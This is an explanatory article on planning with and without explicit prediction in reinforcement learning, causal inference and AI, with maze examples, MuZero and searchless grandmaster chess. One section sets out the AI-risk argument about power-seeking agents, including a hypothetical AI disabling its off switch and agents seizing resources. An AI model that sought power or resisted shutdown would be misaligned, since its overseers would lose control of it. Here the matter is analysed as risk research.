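# Planning without explicit future prediction: whether intelligence requires modelling cause and effect, and how to tell if a machine-learned program does

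## What it means to plan with or without predicting the future

Planning, in the ordinary sense, means considering what different actions would lead to and picking the one with the best result. Computer programs can do this. A chess program, for example, may try out thousands of continuations before it moves. A program can also act well without looking ahead, because training or a programmer has already given it a good response. An observer who sees only the moves may not be able to tell which kind of program is playing. Psychologists, philosophers and AI researchers have asked how to tell the difference, and whether a highly capable agent could do without prediction altogether.

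The idea that planning requires predicting the future is old. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that organisms carry a small-scale model of external reality in their heads and can use it to try out alternatives before acting. In 1948 Edward Tolman showed that rats that had learned a maze could take shortcuts they had never walked.

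### A maze with two boxes

A small maze can introduce most of the vocabulary, which comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn from rewards. A mouse, or a program steering one, starts at S. Going left takes it to room L and then to box X, which holds a reward of 10. Going right takes it to room R and then to box Y, which holds a reward of 1.

| State | Action | Next state | Reward |
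|---|---|---|---|
| S | left | L | 0 |
| S | right | R | 0 |
| L | go on | X | 10 |
| R | go on | Y | 1 |

Each place is a state, a description of the situation at one moment, and each move is an action. A policy is a rule, learned or written, that maps what an agent has observed (and its goal, if someone gives it one) to an action. The best policy here is to go left at S and then keep going.

The first three columns of the table show the maze's transition function, which gives the probability of each next state for the current state and action. In this maze every probability is 0 or 1. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar toy world with ice on the floor, where a mouse slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. If S were icy too, choosing left would lead to L with probability 0.75 and to R with probability 0.25. Left would then be worth 0.75 × 10 +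 0.25 × 1 = 7.75 on average, and right 3.25.

Researchers use "world model" loosely, and *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) warns that papers can report strong progress under one reading of the term and remain incomparable under another. The core idea is predicting the next state from the current state and an action. The transition function describes this relationship, and a world model is anything from which one can compute that function with bounded error. A record of a mouse's current position, however detailed, does not qualify because it isn't enough to work out what would happen if the mouse turned left.

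Suppose the program at S uses a world model. It represents "left, then L, then X, 10" and "right, then R, then Y, 1", compares the two, and goes left because of that comparison. Each is an explicit forecast, which is a representation of what would follow from a possible action, computed while the program is acting and used to choose the action. Planning means forming possible sequences of future actions, judging them by their predicted consequences, and acting on the result.

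The program could also store just two numbers for S, "left 10, right 1", and choose the action with the larger number. These numbers don't represent room L or room R. The program learns them during training and recalls them when needed. Model-free learning can produce them, because it learns values or actions directly from outcomes, with no separate part that predicts the next state. *Model-based decision making and model-free learning* (Drummond and Niv, 2024) gives an everyday example of what the stored numbers lack. A driver with a mental map who hears that the road home is blocked can re-plan at once, while a driver with only stored values has to run into the obstruction, perhaps several times, before the values change.

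"Model-free" describes how engineers built and trained a program, which may still contain a model. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) points to growing evidence that model-free agents learn an implicit model, meaning that they contain information about the transition function even though nobody built or trained them to model it.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

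A transition function describes what actions cause, not only what tends to occur together. Pearl's *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) sorts questions into three levels, which *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) calls seeing, doing and imagining.

The lowest level covers questions about which things occur together. A customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss, and a shop can learn this from its sales records. The notation is P(y | x), the probability of y given that one has observed x. The middle level covers what happens if someone acts, such as the shop doubling a price. This is written P(y | do(x)), where "do" marks that someone has set x from outside rather than just observed it. The top level covers what would have happened otherwise, such as whether a headache that went away after I took an aspirin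 would have gone away without it.

Pearl's main point is that answers at one level do not yield answers at the level above. In an invented example, a shop has as many holiday weeks as ordinary weeks, and charges its high price in 80% of the holiday weeks but only 20% of the ordinary ones. In a holiday week it sells out 80% of the time at the high price and 90% at the low price. In an ordinary week the figures are 20% and 40%. The shop's records will show that it sold out in 68% of high-price weeks and 50% of low-price weeks. Yet if the owner set the price regardless of season, the shop would sell out 50% of the time at the high price and 65% at the low one. Raising the price makes selling out less likely in both kinds of week, but high prices go with selling out in the records because holidays raise both prices and demand.

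The corrected figures come from a formula that Pearl gives for this situation:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

Here z is the kind of week. The formula weights each season by how often it occurs across all weeks, not just high-price weeks. It works only if the season is the only thing that affects both price and sales. Pearl notes that the data can't confirm or refute that assumption in a case like this; it has to come from a causal model. Such a model describes which variables influence which, and how, so that one can work out what would happen if someone set one of them from outside.

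A transition function sits at the middle level and can't answer some questions at the top. Suppose the mouse on the icy floor chooses right, slips, and ends up in L. If it slipped because of a wet paw, it probably would have slipped going left too, but perhaps not if the cause was the way it pushed off to the right. The probabilities 0.75 and 0.25 are the same in both cases.

Pearl concluded in 2018 that machine learning, which he described as fitting functions to data, was stuck at the lowest level. That conclusion follows for a system that only observes, but not for a program that moves through the maze while it trains, because the program chooses its own actions. Pearl himself says that children and AI planners learn the effects of interventions by trying them. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* likewise puts multi-armed bandits, programs that learn which of several options gives the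 highest reward by trying them, at the middle level.

### Programs whose steps nobody wrote

Most of the programs in dispute are neural networks, which are long arithmetic formulas arranged in layers. The first layer receives numbers that describe the input, such as the pieces on a board. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable factors called weights, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. The results, called activations, go to the next layer. The last layer gives the output, such as a score for each possible move. The weights normally stay the same once training ends, while the activations change with every input.

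Training usually starts from random weights. An automatic procedure then adjusts them a little at a time, over many examples or games, to improve a score. Engineers choose the layout, the data and the score, but not the steps by which the finished network gets from a board to a move. Those steps are spread over thousands to billions of unlabelled weights, so reading the training code will not reveal whether the network forecasts anything.

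### Three questions about one program

People arguing about whether a program "plans" often treat three separate questions as one. Did its training use the consequences of actions? Does the finished program contain information about those consequences? Does it compute a forecast while acting?

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a thermostat that learns by trial and error to keep a room at 70°F. At first it switches the heater on and off at random, and the temperature swings wildly. Over many episodes it can settle on a rule of turning the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise. The thermostat learns this rule from the consequences of its actions, but applies it using only the current temperature, without forecasting what will happen. Someone who knew the thermostat's goal could guess from the rule that the heater warms the room, but couldn't work out how fast.

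Kenton and colleagues count a system as an agent only if it would change its policy when its actions came to have different effects. A thermostat alone is not an agent by this test. If someone changed the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would carry on as before and make a cold room colder. But its designers, had they known about the change, would have built it differently, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues reach the same verdict on most policies trained by reinforcement learning, which stay frozen after training.

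Evolution has the same structure on a larger scale. Arbital, an encyclopaedia of AI alignment, observes that it is roughly fair to say spiders weave webs because webs will catch prey, although natural selection has no mind and no model of the world. Selection kept the DNA that had built successful organisms in the past. It differs from real foresight when the environment changes. For example, it did not react at once when humans began to use birth control. Arbital uses the term "pseudoconsequentialism" for behaviour that seems aimed at the future but involves no explicit forecast. Evolution also produced humans, who do forecast, so a training process with no foresight can build a program that has it.

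People can also fail to use information they have. In another of Drummond and Niv's examples, someone who has moved house can plan a new route home from work, but while chatting to a friend may turn towards the old address out of habit, despite knowing where the new one is. By contrast, a hand-written chess program that searches the game tree forecasts at every move without having been trained.

A trained policy could still plan even though its weights no longer change. A neural network does a lot of arithmetic between input and output, and a fixed set of weights could use that arithmetic to search through possible futures, just as a fixed chess program does. Ashton and Franklin (2025), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, take the view that once an agent trained without a model stops learning, it chooses actions by looking them up, without reflection. This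 is true of a policy stored as a literal table, but it does not follow for a network.

Watching a program's moves may not show how it chooses them either. The online essay *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* quotes an example from the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah of two tic-tac-toe players that play identically, though one searches through the game for its best move and the other reads its move from a giant table. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that a language model's accuracy on a test does not by itself show whether it reached its answers by recall, by learned association, or by a search whose steps depend on the problem.

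### Choosing by consequences, and why it matters for safety

Much of the interest in the question comes from an argument about dangerous AI that starts from what Arbital calls consequentialism, meaning a way of thinking rather than the moral theory. A consequentialist agent must predict the outcomes of different actions, rank those outcomes, search for actions that lead to highly ranked ones, and output what it finds. In the maze, it predicts 10 for left and 1 for right, prefers 10, and goes left. A chess program does the same within chess, and people do it across domains. For example, a person might try to win a chess game to win a tournament, so that they can use the prize money to rent a car and drive to the supermarket for milk.

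The worry is that such an agent would find some intermediate steps useful whatever its final goal. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that more space, time, matter and energy help with almost any goal. The claim that many different goals lead to the same intermediate steps is called instrumental convergence. According to Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, this does not require a built-in desire for resources. People buy aeroplane tickets because they want to be somewhere and expect the ticket to get them there, not because they enjoy buying tickets.

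An agent with goal U picks the policy π with the highest expected value, E[U | π]. The convergence claim is that for most goals the best policy falls into the same class, such as "gather resources", even though U doesn't mention resources. The expected value is a forecast, so an agent that cannot predict what extra computing power would do for it has no reason, under this argument, to acquire it.

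The argument in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) applies only to systems that engage in "agentic planning", making and executing plans based on models of the world. These systems must also have "strategic awareness", meaning their models cover the effects of gaining and keeping power over people. AlphaGo, the Go program, plans but lacks strategic awareness because it models only the game. Thermostats do not plan at all. A flawed system without these properties can still do serious harm. Carlsmith imagines one that runs an electrical grid and, in certain storms, sends power only to town A when it should also supply town B. But this system doesn't break into other computers or resist removal, and people can step in and fix it.

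So a capable program that did not model consequences ought to behave differently from one that did, though the difference is less clear than the argument suggests. Arbital concedes that reinforcement could produce similar behaviour without any forecast. If extra computing power happened to improve a system's results, training would strengthen whatever behaviour had obtained that power. Carlsmith mentions a simulated game of hide-and-seek in which OpenAI's agents learned to seize and lock blocks and ramps without being directly rewarded for touching them, and says it is unclear how much the agents were planning. I think the remaining difference is mostly in new situations. A program that repeats what was rewarded can acquire the kinds of resource it has acquired before, but short of lucky generalisation, it has no way to work out that disabling an off switch it never encountered in training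 would serve its goal.

Forecasting is also not enough to make an agent dangerous. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that something can be useful for many goals without agents pursuing it, let alone pursuing it to the point of disempowering humanity. For example, money would help Thorstad with many things, but Thorstad would not rob a bank to get it, because other people's welfare and the rule of law also matter. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds at least some truth in the convergence claim but questions how useful it is for prediction, partly because an agent's options can't always be ranked by how much power they give.

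One response to the danger would be to build capable systems that don't forecast. Arbital gives two reasons for pessimism about this: planning is much of what would make such systems useful, and a program that imitates a planning human closely enough must represent the planning somewhere inside. Carlsmith also expects planning to be valuable, especially in new environments that allow little trial and error, but is more cautious about concluding that machines will need it, arguing that claims that a machine will need some capacity because humans use it for the same task have a poor track record. Carlsmith adds that planning could arise inside a system trained for something else, such as predicting text, and that its designers might be unable to tell.

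## Acting well from stored values instead of forecasts

In the maze with two boxes, a program could go left simply because it learned the values "left 10, right 1" in training. A program can also store more, such as a table of the places it tends to reach, or a model that predicts rewards but little else. What it stores determines which changes in the world it can handle without relearning.

### Action values

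The best-known way to learn such numbers is Q-learning. For every action a in every state s, the learner keeps an action value Q(s, a), which estimates the total reward it will get if it takes that action and then keeps choosing the best ones. The learner multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, here 0.9, for each further move it has to wait, so the 10 in box X is worth 10 to a mouse about to leave room L and 9 to a mouse about to go left at S.

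All the numbers start at zero. After each move the learner adjusts one of them by a rule that Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, write essentially like this:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward the learner has just received, s′ is the state it has just reached, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest value it has stored for any action there. The term in brackets is the gap between the old estimate and a new one based on the latest move. The learning rate η sets how much of that gap the learner closes; at 0.5 it closes half.

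On the first trip left, the move from S to L brings no reward and L's number is still 0, so nothing changes. The move from L to X brings 10 and raises L's number to 5. On the second trip, L's number is already 5 when the learner arrives, so the number for going left at S rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 5 = 2.25.

| Trips to X so far | Value of going on at L | Value of left at S |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 |
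| 2 | 7.5 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 8.75 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 9.38 | 6.19 |
| 10 | 9.99 | 8.90 |

With more trips the value of left settles at 9. Trips to the right bring the value of right to 0.9.

The learner never works out that left leads to X. Repeated trips spread information about later rewards into its stored values, one step further back each time. If the reward lay twenty moves down a corridor, the value at the entrance would stay at zero until the twentieth trip. Repetition also makes the values reflect probabilities. On the icy floor, the value of left would hover around 0.9 × 7.75 = 6.975 because a quarter of the trips end up in R, though the learner never stores the probabilities 0.75 and 0.25. Watkins and Dayan proved in 1992 that Q-learning converges to the values of the best policy if the learner keeps trying every action and its learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace.

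Carvalho and colleagues distinguish a predictive model, which can be used to answer almost any question about the future given enough computing time, from a predictive representation, which stores precomputed answers to a few questions. The 9 is one of these answers. Nobody could reconstruct the maze from 9 and 0.9, because many other mazes would produce the same two numbers.

### Storing where the path leads

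Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, proposed storing something in between, the successor representation. For each state and action, the learner stores how often it expects to visit every other state afterwards, with later visits discounted:

M(s, a, z) = E[Σ_t γ^t · 1(s_{t+1} = z)], starting in s with action a

The term 1(…) equals 1 if the learner is in state z at that moment and 0 otherwise. After the first action, the learner follows its usual policy. For going left at S, the table holds 1 for L and 0.9 for X. For going right, it holds 1 for R and 0.9 for Y. The learner keeps a separate list of rewards, which are 10 for X, 1 for Y and 0 for every other state. To choose, it multiplies the visits to each state by that state's reward and adds up the products, which gives 0.9 × 10 = 9 for left and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for right.

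These are the same values as before, and the learner can acquire the table in much the same way, by nudging its expected visits towards what happened on the latest move. But the table takes more memory. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, note that it grows with the square of the number of states, because it stores expected visits from each state to each other state. Larger problems need a coarser version that predicts features of states rather than the states themselves. In an example from Carvalho and colleagues, a robot has learned that opening the fridge leads to apples and milk, while opening the drawer leads to forks and knives. If someone then asks it for milk, it can pick the fridge without simulating anything.

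It is debatable whether such a table counts as a model. Russek and colleagues call it a sort of long-run transition model, while Carvalho and colleagues stress that it discards the individual steps. But those steps can be recovered from a complete and exact table, because each row is the next place plus 0.9 times that place's own row. For example, the row for left is 1 for L and 0.9 for X, and the row for L is 1 for X. Subtracting 0.9 times the row for L from the row for left leaves only L, which is where left leads. A perfect successor table is therefore a world model by the definition used here, but a learner that only multiplies the table by rewards does not recover the steps.

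### Two changes to the maze

Suppose the maze changes after training, but the learner sees the change only from close by. An experimenter puts the learner in L and in R many times, lets it walk on to the boxes, and then returns it to S. In one version, X has lost its reward. In the other, the rewards are unchanged, but L now leads to Y and R leads to X. Going right from S is the better choice in both versions.

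The table compares the two learners above with a third, which stores a one-step model of what each action leads to next and the reward in each place. This learner chains the steps together when it has to choose.

| What the learner stores | X loses its reward | L and R swap destinations |
|---|---|---|
| Action values | left 9, right 0.9: goes left | left 9, right 0.9: goes left |
| Successor representation | left 0, right 0.9: goes right | left 9, right 0.9: goes left |
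| One-step model | left 0, right 0.9: goes right | left 0.9, right 9: goes right |

The Q-learner chooses wrongly both times because its visits to L and R did not update its stored values for S. After the first change, it needs four unrewarded trips to correct this, as the value of left halves from 9 to 4.5, 2.25, 1.13 and 0.56. After the swap, left is worth 0.9, so its stored value falls towards 0.9 but never below it. A learner that always takes the action with the higher stored value would therefore go left forever, even though right is now worth 9. To discover this, it has to try right at random now and then.

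The successor representation handles the empty box because it keeps rewards separate from visits. It fails after the swap because the row for left at S still records the learner ending up in X, and only a new walk from S can correct that. Russek and colleagues simulated both kinds of change in mazes, and they emphasise that a method that fails such a test will fail it whatever its learning rate or other settings. Researchers have also tested people with similar changes, as in *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*.

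The successor representation fails even after some changes of reward, because its rows hold the visits expected under the learner's old policy. Suppose R had a second door leading to an empty box Z that the trained learner never visits. If a reward of 100 appeared in Z, the learner at S would multiply it by zero expected visits and go left as usual.

A learner can also repair its stored values without forecasting at the moment of choice. It keeps a record of single steps, such as "left at S led to L", and replays them between trips. Each replay moves the stored value of left towards 0.9 times L's new value, and enough replays fix the choice after either change. The learner then acts from stored values alone, although its record of steps amounts to a one-step model. Russek and colleagues point out that this method falls back to ordinary Q-learning when there is no time for replay or when the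 situation is truly new.

### Models that only have to get values right

A one-step model is easy to write down for five places. It is much harder to learn when each state is a video image, most of which has no bearing on the score. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argued that a model with limited capacity should spend it on what planning will use. Their principle rests on the Bellman update, the basic step in calculating values:

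T_π v(s) = E[r + γ v(s′)]

A model's Bellman update for a policy π and a function v is the expected reward of the next move plus the expected discounted value of the next state, if the agent follows π and v gives the value of each state. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and a given set of functions, if they produce the same updates for every policy and function in those sets.

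Suppose a lamp in room L is on half the time when the mouse arrives. "L lit" and "L dark" are different states, but both are worth 10. A model in which the lamp is always on has the wrong transition function but still gives the correct value of 9 for going left. If someone added a reward for arriving in a lit room, the model's value for going left would be wrong, because the two states would then differ in value.

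Grimm and colleagues proved that this holds generally. The more policies and functions a model has to get right, the fewer models qualify, until only the true one remains. In a world with five states and two actions in each, two policies and five functions are enough to determine every transition probability, if they are suitably different. A simplified model is therefore safe only for a limited range of uses, but within that range it can be the better choice. In three small test problems, including balancing a pole on a cart, models trained for value equivalence led to better policies than models of the same size trained to predict the next state.

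The most famous system of this kind is MuZero, which the AI company DeepMind introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019). Its predecessor, AlphaZero, planned with the rules of the game, which its programmers had supplied. MuZero had to learn a substitute for the rules, and it uses three networks. The first turns the board or screen into a list of numbers, called the hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a candidate move and predicts the next hidden state and the reward. The third assigns a value to a hidden state and a probability to each possible next move. MuZero follows imagined lines of play by applying the second network repeatedly. Before each move, it runs 800 such simulations in board games and 50 in Atari games, concentrating on the promising lines.

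During training, MuZero follows recorded games for five moves at a time and adjusts all three networks so that the predicted rewards, values and move probabilities match their targets. The training score does not compare the hidden state with the real board. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) likewise states that the transition function has no target of its own. MuZero still equalled AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly surpassed it at Go, and set a record across 57 Atari games.

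By the definitions used here, MuZero plans and makes explicit forecasts, since it works out the expected results of possible moves while playing and uses them to choose a move. But it may not have a world model, because its training does not ensure that anyone could compute the next board from its hidden state.

*Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) linked a simplified form of MuZero's training score to a version of the value equivalence principle, which suggested that MuZero's model should be value equivalent. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested this by training MuZero agents on two control tasks and the Atari game Breakout. The models predicted rewards well over a few moves but worse over longer stretches, even for the kinds of moves MuZero usually made. They did worst on sequences of moves that MuZero was unlikely to choose.

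He and colleagues then ran MuZero's search without its learned move probabilities and with random play in place of its learned values. The search failed completely in two of the three environments. Normally, the move probabilities keep the search close to familiar play, where the model is most accurate, but this limits how far planning can move MuZero from its current policy. In *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) showed that part of the trouble comes from the training score, which as normally used does not always lead to the correct model or values. They proposed corrections.

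### Prediction without a prediction objective

MuZero's designers trained it to predict rewards and values, but Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019), in *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*, asked whether a predictor could arise in a program trained only to do its task well. At each moment, the policy received the real observation with some "peek probability". Otherwise it received the output of a second network, whose inputs were the previous observation, real or generated, and the last action. The policy had no signal showing which it had received. Training adjusted both networks only to increase the reward, so the second network could output anything that helped.

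In one task the program had to move a cart so that a hanging pole swung up and stayed balanced. It still succeeded when it received a tenth of the frames, and about half the time when it received a twentieth. To find out what the second network had learned, Freeman and colleagues trained new policies entirely inside it, then tested them on the real cart. Some networks trained at peek probabilities of around 3 to 5% produced policies that could swing the real pole up and balance it briefly. At high peek probabilities the program could do the task without a model and did not learn one.

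The models were accurate only where the task required accuracy. In one model, the pole came to rest at a tilt. In a grid world with apples to collect and fires to avoid, a typical network predicted how the view would shift when the program moved down or right, but not when it moved in other directions. A larger network with a less suitable layout produced outputs that nobody could interpret, yet the policies that relied on it did almost as well. Freeman and colleagues also showed that an easy task can require very little accuracy. If the task is to keep an upright pole balanced, a controller designed for a model with random coefficients will in many cases balance the real pole too.

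These results support the limited conclusion that a predictor can emerge from reward alone when a program cannot do its task without one. However, Freeman and colleagues had built a component for it into the program, with the inputs and outputs of a one-step model. Later researchers found planning in a Sokoban-playing network that had no such component. The predictor also only filled in what the program could not see after an action it had already taken, and the policy did not use it to forecast and compare the results of possible actions.

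### Selection on actual outcomes

The online essay *Consequentialism is in the Stars not Ourselves* offers a general reason why a program might do well without working out consequences. The long-run results of an action are very hard to predict, and chaos limits how far ahead anyone can see. Evolution and machine training don't need to predict them, because they let the action happen and keep whatever did well. In the essay's example, a child does not need to estimate how an injury would affect its chances of having descendants, because selection has already made stubbing a toe painful. Training also has far more time and computing power than a program that must respond in a fraction of a second. The essay concludes that most of the weighing of consequences happens during selection, and that the resulting organisms and programs follow rules of thumb that take little computation.

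In the comments, one reader agreed that rules of thumb would serve for most decisions but objected that explicit thought works best in new situations. Another estimated that evolution passes on at most about 75 bits of selection per generation, less information than a programmer writes in a day. The reply was that those bits come from a much more demanding test, the success of a whole organism in a complex environment.

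Selection gets the evaluation of consequences "for free", in the essay's words, only in the sense that the selector doesn't have to compute them. The outcomes still have to happen. In the pole-swinging experiment, 384 programs made 16 attempts each in every one of 10,000 generations, or about 61 million attempts in total. R2D2, the model-free program that held the Atari record before MuZero, used 37.5 billion frames per game, or about 20 years of play at 60 frames a second.

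A learned model can reduce the amount of experience a program needs. With only 200 million frames per game, or about five and a half weeks of play, a version of MuZero reached a median score of 731% of a human tester's, compared with 431% for the best model-free program given the same number of frames. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* also describes model-free methods as needing a lot of data, and Ashton and Franklin observe that the success of these methods depends on experience being easy to obtain.

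Some failures also leave no chance to try again. If box Y held a trap that killed the mouse, a mouse that learned only from its own outcomes could not learn to avoid it. A population of mice could still adapt if enough survived, because those inclined to go right would leave fewer offspring. Engineers often avoid this problem by using a simulator, in which a program can crash a virtual car a million times without damaging a real one. But someone must first have modelled the road and the crash, so the knowledge of consequences comes from the simulator's builders.

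## Whether stored answers can cover hard problems

Stored values were enough for the maze with two boxes because a learner could try every move many times. In chess or conversation, most situations are new, and a program without forecasts would still need good responses to them. Philosophers have asked whether such a program is possible, and AI researchers have asked how large it would have to be.

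### A machine that converses from a list

Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, imagined a machine that holds a sensible typed conversation by looking up every reply. Its programmers first list every conversation that someone could type in an hour and in which at least one party makes sense throughout. When a judge types sentence A, the machine randomly picks a listed conversation that begins with A and prints its second sentence, B. If the judge answers with C, the machine picks a listed conversation that begins with A, B and C and prints its fourth sentence.

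Such a machine could pass an hour-long Turing test, in which a judge exchanges messages with a hidden machine and a hidden person and tries to tell which is which. Block nevertheless said it had "the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers had thought of every clever remark in advance. He compares it to a man who seems to play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once but only copies each one's moves onto the other's board. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, locates the fault in the machine's linguistic behaviour rather than in its internal processes. They disagree about what counts as intelligence, but on either view the machine replies without forecasting anything.

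Block extended the argument from conversation to action. An intelligent being could have eyes that work like a film camera and pass on a series of pictures made of black and white dots. The number of possible series of a given length is finite, so programmers could in principle list a response to each one. A robot with this list could do whatever a person would do in any situation. So no behaviour over a limited time logically requires a forecast at the moment of action, although the programmers would have had to imagine how each situation might develop.

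Block considers the objection that the list of stored conversations would be too long. The objection assumes 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences and a conversation of 100 sentences, which gives (10^15)^100 = 10^1500 conversations, more than there are particles in the universe. Block replies that the argument requires only that the machine be logically possible, even if no one could build it. He concedes that memory-saving tricks would only postpone the combinatorial explosion.

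### How fast a complete table grows

The same problem arises for much simpler machines. If a robot's situation consists of n yes-or-no facts, such as whether a door is open, there are 2^n possible situations. A table with one entry per situation has 1,024 entries for n = 10 and about 1.27 × 10^30 for n = 100. A computer that filled in a billion entries a second would need about 40 trillion years to fill the larger table, almost 3,000 times the age of the universe.

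This arithmetic became part of a dispute in the 1980s, when most AI researchers assumed that a robot should make a plan and then carry it out. Rodney Brooks at MIT instead built robots from layers of simple rules that linked sensors to motors. One layer kept the robot from bumping into things and another made it wander, and none used a central map. Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, since a robot can look again.

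Marcel Schoppers proposed "universal plans" in 1987. A universal plan, which this field now calls a policy, assigns an action to every possible situation in advance, so a robot stacking blocks can carry on at once if a baby knocks them over. AI Magazine's Winter 1989 issue printed an attack on the idea, two replies and a response to the replies.

The attack was Ginsberg (1989), in *Universal Planning*. A designer might hope to avoid a giant table by using an electronic circuit that computes the right action from the sensor readings, so Ginsberg counted circuits as well. With two sensors there are four situations, and if the plan only has to decide whether or not to act, there are 2^4 = 16 possible plans. With n sensors there are 2^(2^n). A circuit of g gates, each with two inputs, can be wired in at most this many ways:

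16^g (g + n)^(2g + a)

A circuit with g gates has 2g + a connections, where a is the number of possible actions (here, 1). Each gate is one of 16 types, and each connection can come from any gate or sensor. If there are more plans than circuits of a given size, some plans have no circuit that small. With 100 sensors, plans outnumber circuits until g reaches about 7 × 10^27, so nearly all plans need roughly that many gates.

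Ginsberg expected chess to be especially hard. A human player who sees a way to win the opponent's queen does not have to work out what happens if the opponent lets the queen be captured, but a universal plan must contain an answer for that case and every other. Moving one piece by one square can also change the best move completely, so Ginsberg saw no reason to think a circuit of reasonable size could hold the plan. An approximate universal plan might be good enough for a video game, but Ginsberg thought it too inflexible for tasks where thinking longer should lead to better choices.

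### Why useful rules can be small

Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, replied that the counting argument is about arbitrary functions, and that useful ones are not arbitrary. The same argument would prove vision impossible, because the number of possible images grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Structure can greatly reduce the number of gates needed. For example, a robot that should move only when all 100 of its sensors read "clear" needs just 99 gates, although it faces about 10^30 situations.

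Ginsberg gave the example of stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake", a problem with more than 9! = 362,880 situations. Chapman wrote a program called Blockhead that copies any stack of blocks, and ran it on a problem with 45 blocks and about 10^56 arrangements. Blockhead's decision-making part has 152 gates. Its other part is a visual system that tracks a handful of markers it can move around the scene.

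Blockhead puts one marker on the bottom block of the stack it has to copy, and another on a spare block with the same letter. It moves any blocks on top of the spare one to the table, one at a time. It then puts the spare block in place, moves the first marker up a level and repeats the process until that marker reaches empty space. It never explicitly predicts the result of a move. It also ignores most of the scene, because it doesn't matter which blocks are in the way.

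These rules work because moving a block onto the table never makes the task impossible. If the table had room for only three blocks, Blockhead could fill it and get stuck. To avoid that, its rules would have to take later moves into account. Chapman called Blockhead a trivial program for a trivial problem and granted that some tasks need plans. Chapman also acknowledged that Pengi, a more ambitious program of the same type by Chapman and Philip Agre, worked only in its own domain, did not improve with practice and could not recognise some kinds of new situation.

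Jonsson and Bäckström (1996), in *On the Size of Reactive Plans*, made the trade-off more precise. They proved that a universal plan cannot be both small and fast and still reach the goal in every solvable problem, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. Here "small" and "fast" mean that the plan's size and running time grow no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Their proof uses a planning problem in which some actions turn switches on or off, and others tick off conditions that the switches satisfy. Reaching the goal requires finding settings that satisfy every condition, and nobody knows a fast general method for doing that.

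Giving up either requirement makes the task easy in principle. An enormous table can supply an answer quickly, and a short program with enough time can make a whole new plan at every step and carry out only its first action. Jonsson and Bäckström stress that their theorem covers any mechanism, including neural networks. It also covers a program that forecasts quickly. The hardest cases require more time or more memory, and forecasting is one way to use the time. The theorem does not rule out a small, fast program that solves most of the cases that come up in practice.

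The trade-off appears between modern systems too. *Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence* (Geffner, 2018) divides them into learners, which derive a function from data or experience, and solvers, which compute an answer to each new problem from a model. On Atari games, the learner DQN and a planner called IW(1) did about equally well. DQN needed a lot of training and then played very fast, while the planner needed no training but took up to half a second per move. The planner kept its search short by discarding any state that had no feature new to the search.

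A solver can also produce compact rules. In one of Geffner's examples, a program has to find a green block by moving a marker one cell at a time. A planner did all the forecasting in advance and computed a controller for a single arrangement of blocks. The controller moves the marker along the table, up each tower and back down. It has only two internal states and no model, yet it finds the green block for any number and arrangement of blocks.

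### Grandmaster chess without search

Chess is a much harder problem on which to test this division of labour. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a neural network to play chess without a search program around it. They took 10 million games people had played on the website Lichess and used Stockfish 16, the strongest chess engine at the time, to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. This gave 15.3 billion labelled moves.

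The network is a transformer, the type used in language models, and the largest version has 270 million weights in 16 layers. It takes a position and a possible move, and gives a probability for each of 128 ranges of winning chance. To choose a move, the program runs the network once for every legal move, about 30 times in a typical position, and plays the move with the highest expected chance of winning.

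The largest network reached a blitz (fast chess) rating of 2895 against people on Lichess, which Ruoss and colleagues place at grandmaster level. They also held a tournament between programs and set them 10,000 puzzles, counting a puzzle as solved only if every move was right. The table includes two programs that learned by playing against themselves, AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, each with and without its usual search.

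| Program | Searches during play | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 9 million weights | no | 2025 | 88.9% |
| Transformer, 136 million weights | no | 2259 | 94.5% |
| Transformer, 270 million weights | no | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, value network only | no | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero | yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, value network only | no | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela | yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
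| Stockfish, as used for the labels | yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

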